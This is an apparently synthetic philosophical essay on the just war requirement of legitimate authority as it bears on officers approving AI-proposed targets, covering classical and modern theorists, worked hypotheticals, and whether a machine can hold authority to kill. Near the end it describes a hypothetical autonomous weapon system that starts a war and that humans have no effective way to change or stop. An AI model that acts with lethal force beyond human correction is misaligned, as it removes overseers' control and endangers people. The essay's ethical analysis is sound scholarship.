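# Legitimate authority and human approval when AI systems propose targets

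## What is legitimate authority, and what does an AI system do when it proposes a target?

Just war theory is the branch of ethics that asks when a war is morally permissible and what the people who fight it may do. It lies between pacifism, which holds that war is never justified, and realism, which holds that morality does not apply in war. One of its oldest requirements is legitimate authority, which means that only an agent entitled to wage war, traditionally the sovereign or the state, may wage it. Writers on the subject have mostly considered kings, popes and cities, and later states and liberation movements. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that propose people and places as targets, which an officer then accepts or rejects. The question of who may order killing in war therefore arises again for individual strikes.

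### The conditions of a just war

Theorists divide the subject in two. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the resort to war and judges the war as a whole, including the decision to go on fighting it. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct, that is, the particular acts that make up the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the six usual conditions for resorting to war:

- Just cause: the war is an attempt to prevent the right kind of injury, such as an invasion.
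- Legitimate authority: whoever fights the war has the standing to fight wars of that kind.
- Right intention: that party really means to achieve the just cause and does not use it as a pretext.
- Reasonable prospects of success.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm that it does.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful way of achieving the cause exists.

The list for conduct in war is shorter. Discrimination requires fighters to tell military objectives from civilians and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality requires them to keep the harm they foresee but do not intend in proportion to the military advantage. Necessity requires them to use the least harmful feasible means.

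Proportionality and necessity appear on both lists, though what is weighed differs, while authority appears only on the list for the resort to war. An officer who approves a strike is acting within a war, so the standard questions are whether the target is military, whether the harm to civilians is excessive, and whether a less harmful means would suffice. None of these questions concerns whether this officer was the right person to decide. Military law and military organisation provide answers to that question, but the moral theory, as textbooks present it, does not.

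Philosophers also disagree about how much each condition matters. Benbaji (2015), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, presents the traditional theory as holding that a war is just if and only if it meets all six conditions, so a war without legitimate authority is unjust even if it meets the other five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using the conditions as a checklist. On its account, only proportionality and necessity must always be met, because a war that fails the other tests may still be the least awful option available to those who fight it.

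### The classical tests

Augustine, the North African bishop whose remarks on war later writers collected and systematised, wrote in *Against Faustus* that the reasons for a war matter greatly, and so does the authority of those who begin it. He held that the natural order, which aims at peace, gives the monarch the power to undertake war if he thinks it advisable, and gives soldiers the duty to fight for the peace and safety of the community. He added that a righteous man may fight on the orders of an ungodly king, and that the soldier stays innocent even if the command is wrong, because his position makes obedience a duty.

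In that passage, authority gives one person the decision to go to war and frees the people who carry it out from blame. Modern philosophers separate these two functions, which Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, calls the restrictive and the permissive authority criterion. Early jurists needed the permissive one because, as Benbaji recounts, they used the sovereign's authority to explain why a soldier under orders did not break God's prohibition on killing.

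Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave the requirement of legitimate authority its best-known form in his *Summa Theologiae*. New Advent's *Question 40. War* lists three things a just war needs: the authority of the sovereign, just cause and right intention. Aquinas gives three arguments for the first. A private person has no business declaring war, because he can take his grievance to his superior's court. He also has no business summoning the people together, which war requires. Finally, those in authority are responsible for the common good, and just as they use the sword against criminals at home, they may use it against enemies abroad.

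One test that follows from this is whether a person can still appeal to someone higher. If he can, he may not start a war. Another is whether he acts on behalf of the community in his care. A ruler's right to use force comes with his responsibility for a city, kingdom or province, so a lord with a large army has no right to fight over a personal grudge.

Aquinas also explained how the authority to use force passes down to soldiers. Christ's warning that those who take the sword will perish by it seemed to condemn every soldier. Aquinas, following Augustine, answered that to "take the sword" means to arm oneself against another's life without the command or permission of a lawful authority. A private person who fights by the authority of the sovereign or a judge uses the sword "as commissioned by another", so the warning does not apply to him. Ordinary soldiers therefore need a commission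 that leads back to someone with sovereign authority. This remark about delegation bears more directly on an officer who approves strikes than Aquinas's famous sentence about who may declare war.

Writers often add that a legitimate authority must declare its war openly, a test that goes back to the Roman statesman Cicero. In a passage of *On Duties* that *Cicero on Just War* reproduces, he held that no war is just unless it follows a formal demand for restoration or a formal announcement and declaration. He was reporting Roman practice, in which a body of officials, the *fetiales*, delivered the ultimatum. Aquinas treats declaring war as the business of rulers but does not make open declaration a separate condition. He holds that nobody may deceive an enemy by lying or breaking a promise, but that a commander may lay ambushes and ought to hide his plan of campaign. The public is entitled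 to know that there is a war and who is waging it, but nothing in the classical texts entitles the enemy to notice of a particular attack.

### The problem that the requirement solved

In medieval Europe, emperors, popes, kings, barons, bishops and cities held overlapping powers, and many had armed men. Parry notes that the main question for the founders of the tradition was which of these bodies had the right to make war at all. *Just war and the question of authority* (Braun, 2018) follows the historian James Turner Johnson in reading the rule as a deliberate attempt to restrain the many parties whose claims to a right to use force had produced widespread banditry and warlordism. Church lawyers ruled out the Church itself, on the ground that only the worldly power could bear the sword, and private persons, because they had superiors to appeal to. That left the ruler who had no superior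 in worldly affairs. The rule also distinguished *bellum*, war for the common good, from *duellum*, the use of arms by knights and nobles without a sovereign's authority, though the two looked alike in practice.

Medieval jurists were slow to agree on who counted as such a ruler. Gratian, who compiled the standard collection of church law in the twelfth century, defined a just war as one that a public authority wages to avenge injuries. *The Cambridge History of Medieval Canon Law* (2022) observes that he did not specify which authorities he meant. *War and Sovereignty in Medieval Roman Law* (2014) documents how widely the answers differed. Gratian had changed Augustine's "prince" to a plural, and the canonist Rufinus accepted that a number of public authorities could wage war. A century later, Pope Innocent IV held that only a prince without a superior could declare war in the proper sense.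 His contemporary Hostiensis thought most of the wars of his day were unjust and wanted every dispute to go to a judge, and in the last resort to the pope. Accursius, a commentator on Roman law, held that cities subject to the empire that made war were thieves, not lawful combatants. By the fourteenth century the jurists of Roman law had tied the right of war to sovereignty, and some of them accepted the awkward consequence that, where no higher court existed, the sovereign judged the justice of his own cause.

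Even in its own time, the requirement was partly circular and did not cover all fighting. The political theorist Jens Bartelson, whom Braun quotes, points out that a war was just because a prince waged it, while the right to wage war was what made him a prince. Innocent IV also allowed anyone to fight back on the spot to defend himself or his property, which he called defence rather than war. Authority was required for more deliberate uses of force, such as punishing a wrong or recovering seized property. An officer who picks a target from a list, hours or days after the behaviour that put it there, is closer to using force in this deliberate way, even when the war as a whole is defensive.

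On Johnson's reading, medieval writers also expected the sovereign to act as a judge who determined whether the cause was just and the intention right. For that reason, he argues, authority came before the other conditions in logic as well as in order. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, whom Braun cites against Johnson, doubts that Aquinas made authority a formal precondition of just cause. They disagree about the structure of the theory, but on either reading the ruler answers for the common good and may use force only within the bounds of justice. He could hardly stay within those bounds without examining the case.

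### How a machine proposal comes about

A machine proposal is a person, object or place that an AI system puts forward as a possible target. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list the data behind such proposals: satellite imagery, communications, geographic information, biometric data, audio signals and signatures (characteristic traces, such as those a vehicle or radar gives off). Intercepted calls and phone location records are similar material. No staff could look through all of it by hand, which is a large part of the software's appeal.

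Armies have used computers for such work for decades, but the older programs followed fixed rules. For example, a program that works out how far an aircraft can fly puts fuel and speed into a formula that anyone can check. Newer systems learn from examples. Engineers give the software many labeled examples, such as images that do and do not contain a rocket launcher, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well enough. The finished model takes in a new image and returns a detection, often with a score for how strongly the image resembles the launchers in the examples. Even the model's makers may find it hard to explain how it reached a particular output.

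A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a launcher only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes under similar conditions. Somebody also has to choose a threshold. Only objects that score above it appear on a screen, perhaps in order of rank, as markers on a map with a label, coordinates and some of the supporting material. By the time an officer sees a proposal, other people have made choices that affect it, about the data, the labels and the threshold, and they made most of those choices without this target in mind.

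### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International debate has long focused on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may have more influence. They also question the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

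In a hypothetical case, an army wants to stop rocket fire from a district with 20,000 mobile phones, 40 of which belong to members of rocket crews. Software compares the calls and movements of every phone with those of known crew members and lists the phones that look similar. It finds 36 of the 40 and wrongly lists only one in every 200 of the other 19,960, or about 100 phones. The list therefore has about 136 entries, of which only 36, roughly one in four, belong to crew members.

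Suppose an AI system puts a phone in a farmhouse at the top of its target list. The officer reviewing the list sees a high score, the label "rocket crew" and a record of several visits to fields used to launch rockets. On live drone video, she sees a man loading metal tubes onto a truck. She confirms that the farmhouse is not a protected site and that nobody else is in view, then orders the strike. But the man repairs irrigation pumps, and he visited those fields because his customers farm them. He also visited forty other fields, which the screen did not show.

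A human being ordered that killing, and it would not have happened without her order. She was free to refuse, but the software's output had already shaped her decision. It singled out this farmhouse from thousands of buildings. It labeled the man "rocket crew" before she saw him, and that label changes how a length of pipe looks. The data included visits that would have cleared him, but the screen did not show them. If she had refused, she would have moved on to the next entry on the same list. Whatever she decided, she would not have been shown the four crew phones that the software missed.

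A commander who relied on an informant or a tired analyst could have made the same mistake, and commanders have always chosen among options that someone else prepared. But an analyst can explain why a name is on the list, and would take far longer to produce 136 names. The invented case shows that a human can order a strike that software shaped, but it isn't evidence of how often approvers make mistakes or whether they would do better without the software.

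With a small change, the same software becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Suppose the officer launches an armed drone in the evening, and it circles the district and attacks any listed phone whose score passes a set value. A human still decides to launch the drone, but does so before anyone or anything has selected the farmhouse as a target. With decision support, the last human decision comes after a target has been selected, so the person making it can consider a particular man or building. This is the moral advantage usually claimed for decision support, and it depends on her actually considering the target.

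Nadibaidze and colleagues say the working assumption behind these systems is that humans still make the final decisions on the use of force, but they see a risk that in some situations those humans will not involve themselves enough or think critically enough. Governments rely on the same assumption when they answer critics of military AI by saying that a human decides. In the farmhouse case that answer would be accurate, but it would leave open whether the officer held the kind of commission Aquinas described, and whether checking a map and a few minutes of video amounted to the judgment he expected from whoever holds the sword.

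## Does a rule about who may wage war apply to the approval of a single strike?

The rule does not appear to apply to a single strike. Legitimate authority is a condition for going to war, and an officer who approves a strike is acting in a war her government entered, perhaps years earlier. If the government had that authority, the requirement is already met, and the only remaining questions concern the officer's conduct. If it did not, the war was wrong from the start, and care over who approves a strike cannot change that.

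The usual way of sorting the conditions for going to war supports this answer. Parry (2015), in *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency*, borrows a scheme from the philosopher Christopher Toner in which each condition answers a question we could ask about any act: what someone did, why, how, and who did it. Authority answers "who", which here means a whole belligerent (a state or something like one) rather than an individual officer.

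### The restrictive and the permissive criterion

Parry thinks that this textbook requirement is only half of what writers on war have meant by authority. He calls it the restrictive authority criterion, which holds that a war is permissible only if the party waging it has certain properties, such as being a state or representing a people. The other half, the permissive authority criterion, holds that individuals who fight for a party with the right properties may do things that private persons may not. The restrictive criterion applies to a government when it goes to war, while the permissive criterion applies to every act of killing in that war.

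Parry's argument for taking the permissive criterion seriously starts from the common belief, which is also roughly the law, that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, even if one side's war is unjust, as long as they attack only combatants. Private life has no such rule. Parry considers two attempts to derive it from ordinary morality and rejects both. One is that anybody who threatens others loses the right not to be attacked. But the victim of an attempted murder who fights back also threatens someone, and she keeps her rights. The other is that soldiers consent to the risk when they enlist. Parry responds with the example of Julie, who agrees to guard a witness against the Mafia. She accepts the risk of being shot, but an assassin who shoots her still wrongs her.

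Anyone who keeps the common belief must therefore hold that special rules apply in war, and must be able to tell war from other violence. Parry imagines a criminal gang, the Zepos, who declare war on the state to protect their business. They identify themselves clearly, attack only soldiers and use no more force than they need. When accused of murder, they reply that their bad aims are a matter of *jus ad bellum*, and that they kept every rule of *jus in bello*. The soldiers of an unjust state also lack a just cause and still come under the rules, so the gang's lack of one does not answer this defence. The better answer is that the rules never covered the Zepos, because of who they are. Parry concludes that authority fixes the jurisdiction of the rules of conduct, meaning whom they cover, while discrimination and proportionality are part of their content.

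The officer at the screen gets her authority to approve a strike from the sovereign. She may approve the death of a stranger many miles away because she fights for a body that has the authority to wage war, and without that connection she would be a private person arranging a killing.

However, the permissive criterion depends on whom a person fights for, and an army cook fights for the same state as a general. To get from the state's authority to this officer's right to approve this strike, we need the further premise that a person acts on behalf of the state only when she stays within the power it gave her. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Parry quotes, comes close to this premise when she reserves the right to attack and kill to "rulers and those they command to do it". Aquinas's remark about the commissioned sword comes close too. The premise is plausible because we accept it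 elsewhere. For example, a tax clerk who signs an arrest warrant does not act for the state merely because it employs him. But Parry's criterion does not include the premise, and much of the argument below depends on it.

The law offers some support. In *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, Finlay (2019) argues that international law lets states keep armies and legally require soldiers to obey orders to fight, within the law of armed conflict. A soldier is therefore legally free to fight but usually not to refuse. Finlay calls the state's ability to put soldiers in this position, with or without a just cause, its "Lesser Authority". If a soldier's licence to kill comes with a duty to follow orders, then it plausibly covers only killings ordered by someone entitled to order them.

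*Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* separates private wars, in which individuals defend their own rights with their own means, from public wars, which defend something held in common, such as self-government, or rely on conscription and taxes. Anyone who wages a public war without authority dominates the people whose lives and money it uses. The article applies the requirement of authority to how a war is fought as well as to the decision to go to war. A drone strike relies on public means, so an officer who orders one without the authority to do so would be using those means for a private decision.

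### The groups that may veto a war

Benbaji divides the people involved in a war into four groups, which he names as follows:

- Actor: the people who fight the war. Some are decision-makers, generally the government, and others are enactors, generally the army.
- Political Society: the larger group in whose name Actor fights.
- Beneficiary: the group for whose good Actor fights.
- Bearer: the group that supplies the resources and runs the risks on Actor's side.

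In a war of national defence, Political Society, Beneficiary and Bearer are normally the same people. In other wars they are different groups. In the first Gulf War, the allies fought in the name of the United Nations and for the benefit of Kuwait, but the burdens fell on a much smaller group than the UN's full membership.

Benbaji takes legitimate authority to mean that Political Society, Beneficiary and Bearer may each veto the war. He argues that Beneficiary and Bearer should have vetoes because they are better judges of the war than its leaders. Leaders can win fame and power through war at little personal risk, which distorts their judgment. The supposed beneficiaries know better than the leaders how much they value what is being fought for, and those who bear the war's burdens are quick to object to an avoidable war. A veto from either group is therefore a sign that the war lacks a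 just cause, or is unnecessary or disproportionate. Leaders should let the veto replace their own assessment instead of weighing it as one more consideration, an idea Benbaji takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

That argument does not work for Political Society, which may have nothing to gain or lose and no special knowledge. Benbaji bases its veto on fairness, using the example of two parties, Greens and Capitalists, who disagree about how to use some resources. If they cannot agree, the resources vanish and each side gets 0. If one side wins, the outcome is worth 10 to the winner and −2 to the loser, each judging by its own values. A procedure that gives each an even chance is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 to each, so both have reason to accept it. Their acceptance would be pointless if the loser could then ignore the result. In the same way, the people in whose name a war is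 fought must have a say in the decision, and their leaders must respect the outcome even when they think it mistaken.

None of these vetoes applies to a single strike, but two of Benbaji's cases suggest what his account implies further down the chain of command. In the first, a general sees that a rival state is about to attack unjustly, but the politicians do not see the danger. He attacks first, conceals that he did so, and saves thousands of lives. Benbaji grants that the war may be just, but holds that the general violated the requirement of legitimate authority, because the chain of command is his society's accepted way of settling such disagreements and he shut his fellow citizens out of it. In the second, armed volunteers patrol the United States border. Even if ordinary Americans support them, they act as private persons because they hold no public position.

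In both cases the decision is flawed regardless of its outcome. Benbaji cites a parallel argument about criminal law by the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn, who holds that good reasons for an act are not enough to justify it. The appropriate person must also consider those reasons and decide. An army wants roughly the same from whoever approves a strike.

Armies could not function if everyone examined every order, so some people decide and others obey. Benbaji also argues that only a legitimate political authority, not a mafia or a private person, has the moral power to divide the work this way and let those who carry out orders follow them blindly. On this view, a drone crew may launch on an officer's word because an institution with that power gave her the job of deciding, but only if she actually judges the strike.

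### Authorization as a weight in the balance

Lazar, in *Authorization and The Morality of War*, makes authority part of the calculation of proportionality. Fighting without the authorization of the community one claims to fight for counts morally against the war. Authorization also transfers community members' reasons to the people who fight for them, which gives those people more to weigh against the harm. To use invented figures, a war is proportionate if the goods it secures weigh 100 and the considerations against it weigh 95. If fighting without authorization adds 10 to the weight against it, the same war is disproportionate. Lazar concludes that if democracies are better at gaining their communities' authorization, some wars may be proportionate only when democracies fight them.

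*Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* agrees with much of this but rejects the idea that a state's authority comes from its members' authorization. It argues that a state may act for a community because it administers justice competently and can settle disagreements through common laws. Applied to approvals, Lazar's account would require an officer's power to trace back to the will of the people she defends, while the rival account would require only that it trace back to a lawful institution.

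### Obeying a mistaken order

Dividing the work between those who decide and those who carry out the decisions is easy to defend when the decisions are right. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, Estlund takes the harder case of an unjust war and argues that, under the right conditions, a soldier must still obey ordinary commands, including lethal ones.

The argument resembles a familiar one about punishment. A jailer may believe that a prisoner is innocent, but if a fair court convicted the prisoner, the jailer should normally carry out the sentence, because deciding guilt is the court's job and the courts could not work if every jailer retried the case. A state can likewise make an honest mistake about whether its war is just. If it reached its decision by a sound procedure, a soldier who disagrees is not entitled to substitute his own judgment, and he does right to obey the order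 even though it is mistaken.

Estlund says that warring nations have not often met the democratic conditions for legitimate authority, so their declarations of war have often not bound soldiers. Lefkowitz (2010) reads him as saying that individuals may judge for themselves whether the wars they fight are just, but should not be held responsible for the injustice of a war that the state believes to be permissible. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund defends Massimo Renzo, who has argued for a similar duty. Estlund accepts that some of the considerations a soldier is supposed to leave to his superiors may be so compelling that the authority lapses, but argues that the taking of innocent life is not obviously compelling enough.

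Many readers will find that hard to accept. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that do not. It adds that both assume that the facts, not the agent's beliefs, determine whether an act is right, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to carry out a wrongful order. The comparison with punishment is also weak in one respect, because a convict is both subject to and protected by the courts of the state that punishes him. An enemy soldier, or a villager mistaken for one, does not belong to the state whose procedure selected him as a target, so the procedure gives him no reason to accept its mistakes, however fair it is to that state's own citizens.

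### The reductivist objection

All these accounts assume that an institution can affect what a person may do to a stranger. The philosophers Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe, the best-known defenders of reductivism, reject that assumption. Reductivists hold that only the principles that govern killing between private individuals can justify killing in war.

Parry breaks the view into two theses. The continuity thesis is that the same moral principles apply in war as everywhere else, although war is larger and more complicated. The content thesis is about what those principles are. A person who contributes to a threat of serious unjust harm can become liable to defensive force, which means that he loses his right not to be killed. Killing him then does him no wrong if it is necessary and proportionate. Killing someone who is not liable can be justified only if he consents to it or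 if it prevents much greater harm to others, which is called a lesser-evil justification.

If these principles are right, both authority criteria fail. The restrictive criterion is false because a war in which every killing has one of the two justifications is permissible whoever fights it. In an example Benbaji discusses, Fabre thinks it unreasonable to say that America's war against the Axis would have been unjust if Franklin Roosevelt had gone ahead without Congress or public support. She also accepts that disorganised groups, and even individuals, can have a right to go to war. The permissive criterion is false because, when a killing has neither justification, acting for a state cannot supply one. McMahan (2012) argues in *War* that the relations people set up among themselves within a state cannot extend their permission to harm people outside it. Reductivists agree that size and organisation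 matter, since they affect whether a war can succeed, but they give authority no independent weight.

McMahan also rejects the idea, found in Augustine and Hobbes, that the ruler is responsible for a war and the soldier is only his instrument. Soldiers are responsible for some of what they do, and even under the traditional theory they are to blame if they obey an order to break the rules of conduct. If they had no responsibility at all, their acts would be neither permissible nor impermissible, like the acts of a robot. McMahan imagines an army whose soldiers vote on whether to go to war. They have no ruler to take the blame, but it would be arbitrary to forbid them to fight a war that other soldiers could fight under orders. A soldier also can't find out whether he may kill someone by asking who will be held responsible afterwards.

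On McMahan's account, ignorance and duress can provide an excuse, meaning a reason not to blame somebody who has acted wrongly, but they do not make the act right.

McMahan allows the law to differ from morality. People at war often have false beliefs and selfish motives, so a legal rule that departs from morality may lead them to behave better. A reductivist could therefore support strict rules about who may approve a strike, and punish officers who break them, without thinking that the rules settle whether a particular killing was wrong. Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, replies that McMahan gives institutions too little importance.

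### The reply from consent

Parry shares the reductivists' concern with individual rights and tries to restore the authority requirement without abandoning that concern. In his example, Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, and Vicky, who is competent to decide, refuses Rachel's help. Angela is liable to defensive force, but it seems wrong for Rachel to use it on Vicky's behalf. Ordinary self-defence therefore contains something like the authority requirement, because a particular person may lack the standing to act on a justification for harming an attacker. A war fought for people who do not want it would have the same defect, even if every enemy soldier were liable.

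Two people can settle such a matter between them, but a population rarely agrees, and Parry examines why it is hard to say whose consent counts. If every citizen of a country has a vote on foreign intervention, a majority that persecutes a minority can veto the minority's rescue. If only the victims have a vote, neighbours who will face stray bombs and many refugees have no say. Taxpayers in the intervening country also have a claim to a say, unless they have a duty to help anyway.

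Majority rule also has a problem. Suppose kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group, and Rachel can shoot the kidnappers from a distance. Two of the captives want her to, but the other eight refuse because they are committed to nonviolence. Parry thinks she may shoot, since the eight have no right to refuse on behalf of the two. But if one victim's consent is always enough, the consent requirement constrains almost nobody.

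Parry suggests three ways to strengthen it. Wars often defend things that belong to a people collectively, such as territory, and a collective decision suits those. Wars also endanger the people they are meant to protect, who should have a say in that risk. Finally, a defender who harms bystanders has to appeal to the good of the people he is defending, which is harder when they reject the defence. Parry regards the project as unfinished, but the standing he describes still helps in thinking about approvals, because consent can depend on who is acting, as when Vicky might refuse Rachel but welcome the police.

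### One killing, three approvers

Suppose the man at the farmhouse, in the district from which rockets were being fired, really does belong to a rocket crew. He is preparing a launch against a town, nobody else is near him, and only a strike will stop him in time. The army is fighting a just war of defence. The same missile kills him in each of three versions of this case.

In version (a), a major approves the strike. She has engagement authority, the delegated power to order an attack on a given target. In version (b), a captain approves it. She has the same training and sees the same screen, but she knows she does not have engagement authority, and the major is in the next room. In version (c), an analyst whose job is to prepare target files uses the major's terminal and login to approve the strike. The log shows the major's name, and the drone crew believes the order came from her.

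The table applies each view to the three versions. Benbaji, Estlund and Lazar write about wars, so their rows extend their views to a single strike.

| View | (a) Major | (b) Captain | (c) Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority concerns only the resort to war | Permissible | Permissible, but a breach of discipline | Permissible, but a breach of discipline |
| Permissive criterion, covering everyone who fights for the state | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
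| Permissive criterion, covering only those who act within delegated power | Permissible under the rules of war | Permissible only if a private person could do it | Permissible only if a private person could do it |
| Benbaji | Properly decided | A proper target, wrongly decided | As for the captain, and the crew obeys someone with no deciding role |
| Estlund | The crew has a duty to obey | No binding order | No binding order, though the crew cannot know it |
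| Lazar | The community's reasons support the strike | Lack of authorization counts against it | Lack of authorization counts against it |
| Reductivism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Parry's reply from consent | She has standing if those she defends accept the army's protection | Her standing is doubtful | His standing is doubtful |

The delegated-power reading makes little difference in this version of the case. A private person may kill a man who is about to fire a rocket at a town if nothing else will stop him, so the captain and the analyst can rely on the ordinary right to defend others. The reading matters more if the strike will also kill a neighbour. The rules of war forbid the strike if her death would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Ordinary morality is stricter and requires that the strike prevent a much greater harm. In some cases, therefore,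 the major may go ahead and the captain may not.

The contrast is sharper in an unjust war. On the common view of soldiers, the major may still kill an enemy fighter. If the captain's lack of delegated power puts her outside the rules of war, she has only the rights of a private person, who may not kill someone defending himself against aggression. Reductivists would condemn the major along with the other two. So engagement authority would matter most to the morality of killing in wars that should not be fought at all, which is an uncomfortable result for its defenders.

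It is easier to argue that the captain and the analyst wrong someone other than the dead man. Both make a decision that their society gave to another person, and the analyst also deceives the crew, who set aside their own judgment because they believed the major had used hers.

### When the machine was wrong

Now suppose the man is the pump repairer from the original farmhouse case. The AI system labelled him a member of a rocket crew based on an incomplete record of his visits, and the major, the captain or the analyst approves the strike in good faith on that evidence.

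For a reductivist, all three approvals change from permissible to wrong, because the man did nothing to lose his right not to be killed and his death prevented no greater harm. Engagement authority cannot justify the major's approval, and the machine's score cannot justify any of the three, though it can be part of an excuse. The strength of each person's excuse depends on how carefully they looked. A captain who studied the video closely and asked for the man's other movements may have a better excuse than a major who did neither.

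The major seems likely to gain more from the permissive criterion. Parry defends it with Raz's idea that a person can have authority over others if those others do better, on the whole, by obeying her than by judging for themselves. Even a mistaken order to kill can then be binding, unless the mistake is clear without repeating the whole reasoning, or there is good evidence that the person giving the order is incompetent, lying or procedurally compromised. In version (a), this could apply to the drone crew, who had no way of seeing the missing visits. In version (c), the order had no authority, so the crew has at most an excuse.

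But the major gave the order to kill this man rather than obeying one. A permission that comes from obedience belongs to the subordinates of the person who decides. She could claim it for this choice of target only by saying that she was deferring to the software, and she would then have to show that an officer can owe a program that kind of deference.

On Estlund's view, a soldier's duty to obey a mistaken order depends on whether a sound procedure produced it. The soldier may leave the decision to others because they are honestly looking into it, and in a strike that is the approver's job. If she examines each entry in the invented list of phones and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, a rare error is comparable to a wrongful conviction by a fair court. If she approves the list as it stands, 100 of the 136 strikes are aimed at the wrong person, and a crew that knew this would have no reason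 to trust her orders over its own judgment. But the order may look the same on the crew's screen in either case, so the crew may be unable to tell whether it has a duty to obey.

The community's authorization does not give the major a reason to kill a man who repairs pumps. The people under rocket fire have strong reasons to want the crews stopped, and on Lazar's account those reasons can pass to the major, but they are not reasons to kill this man. The townspeople might accept the risk that a stray missile hits one of them, but they cannot accept that risk on his behalf. Benbaji's account does not give him a veto either, because he is not one of the people in whose name, for whose good or at whose expense the army fights.

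Under Benbaji's division of labour, the crew relied on the major to judge whether this man should die. If she took the high score as settling the matter, she was relying on the software, and nobody on the army's side made that judgement, although everyone held the post that the army had given them. By Thorburn's standard for criminal law, she was the appropriate person to decide, but in that case she did not consider the reasons for the decision.

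## Can a machine hold authority to kill, or be given it?

A major who lets a program's high score decide whether a man is killed treats the program as if it had authority over her. It could have that authority either because it is right more often than she is or because the army granted it, as the army grants authority to majors.

### Authority through accuracy

Raz gives the best argument that accuracy can confer authority. Under his normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B will act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following A's directions than by judging for herself. His independence condition limits this to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom her clients marry, because people have good reason to make that choice themselves, even if they make it badly.

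If a machine can pass this test, the view of mistaken orders that Parry (2014) defends in *Authority and Harm in War* implies that a drone crew could have a duty to kill the pump repairer because a program had put him on a list.

Suppose an army must identify which of 1,000 men in a district belong to rocket crews, and 200 of them do. A machine classifies 95% of the men correctly and an analyst 90%. Each is as accurate with crew members as with everyone else, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 140 men, and the machine will be right about 95 of them and the analyst about 45. An analyst who always follows the machine will classify 950 men correctly, while one who always trusts her own judgment will classify 900 correctly. On these figures, the machine seems to pass Raz's test.

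A person who judges for herself can still consult the machine without always obeying it. For example, the army could attack only the men whom both she and the machine list as targets.

| Who must list the man | Crew members listed, of 200 | Other men wrongly listed, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 180 | 80 |
| Machine alone | 190 | 40 |
| Both | 171 | 4 |

Requiring the analyst and the machine to agree classifies 967 men correctly, more than the machine does alone, but misses 19 more crew members. Accuracy improves because most men in the district belong to no crew. The analyst would reject 55 of the machine's 230 entries, and 36 of those rejections would be correct. If she could also add names, 76 of the 85 she added would be wrong. An analyst who is less accurate than the machine can therefore still improve its list if she can only remove names.

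These results depend on her mistakes being independent of the machine's. If she sees only the record that misled the machine, as the officer in the farmhouse case did, she may approve all 40 wrong entries. Counting right answers also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but few people think that missing a crew member is as bad as killing a man who repairs pumps.

An approver has to get more than identification right. A machine that picks out crew members well may be useless for judging whether a neighbour's death would be excessive. Raz expects authority to vary by subject. In his example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although she is in other matters.

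The independence condition seems easier to meet. An analyst has no stake in choosing who dies comparable to a client's stake in choosing a husband, and an innocent man under observation has good reason to prefer the more accurate judge. The condition is a problem only if someone else, such as the target or the public, has a claim to have a human decide.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to obey

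A machine with a good record is something like an expert, whose word is a reason to believe something. A reliable forecast of rain gives me reason to expect rain, but leaving my umbrella at home isn't disobedience, and I can disregard the forecast once I am standing in sunshine. An order is a reason to act, and it can bind even someone who thinks it mistaken. A major who treats the machine's score as evidence must therefore set it aside when she finds better evidence, but she has no need to look for any if she treats the score as an order.

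Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, defend this separation for automated decisions in places such as courts and universities. They follow Lazar in distinguishing who may exercise power, how they should exercise it, and for what ends. Accuracy and expertise concern how power is exercised. In their example, someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does still has no right to manage it.

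Raz could accept that example because his independence condition already covers it, since people have good reason to run their own finances. A better test is another case they mention, in which a magistrate, rather than a man called Joe, decides on bail. Suppose Joe is better than the magistrate at predicting who will abscond. She would be foolish to ignore him, but he has no authority to release anybody, and a jailer who opened a cell on his word would have no defence. The machine likewise has no authority, however well it predicts, unless someone entitled to grant it authority does so.

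An army could try to give a machine authority by ordering its analysts to follow it. Some motorways have electronic signs that automatically lower the speed limit when traffic is heavy. The sign supplies the number, but drivers have to obey it because the highway authority made it binding. In the same way, a commander who orders analysts to approve everything above a certain score has made a decision about a whole class of people, most of whom he will never hear of. The analysts would be obeying him, and their approval could not authorize a strike that he had no authority to order.

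### Authority given in advance

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) considers how far a state can take this kind of general permission. He imagines a system that a state installs in peacetime and leaves to decide for itself whom to attack and when, rather than a weapon that officers release during a war. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) observe in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* that just war theory's requirement of a lawful authority does not concern the weapons armies use during a war. That objection does not apply to Phillips's case, because the weapon begins the war.

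He makes his example as favorable to the system as he can. One part of the system monitors armed groups abroad and pieces together intelligence that points to an imminent attack. The threat is real, and diplomacy would not stop it. The system sends out machines that can tell fighters from civilians, capture people when possible and kill only when necessary. It may notify the armed forces, but they have little time to respond and no effective way to change what it does. Soldiers arrive afterwards to take prisoners and hold the area. The operation ends the threat, and the state that owns the machines loses none of its people.

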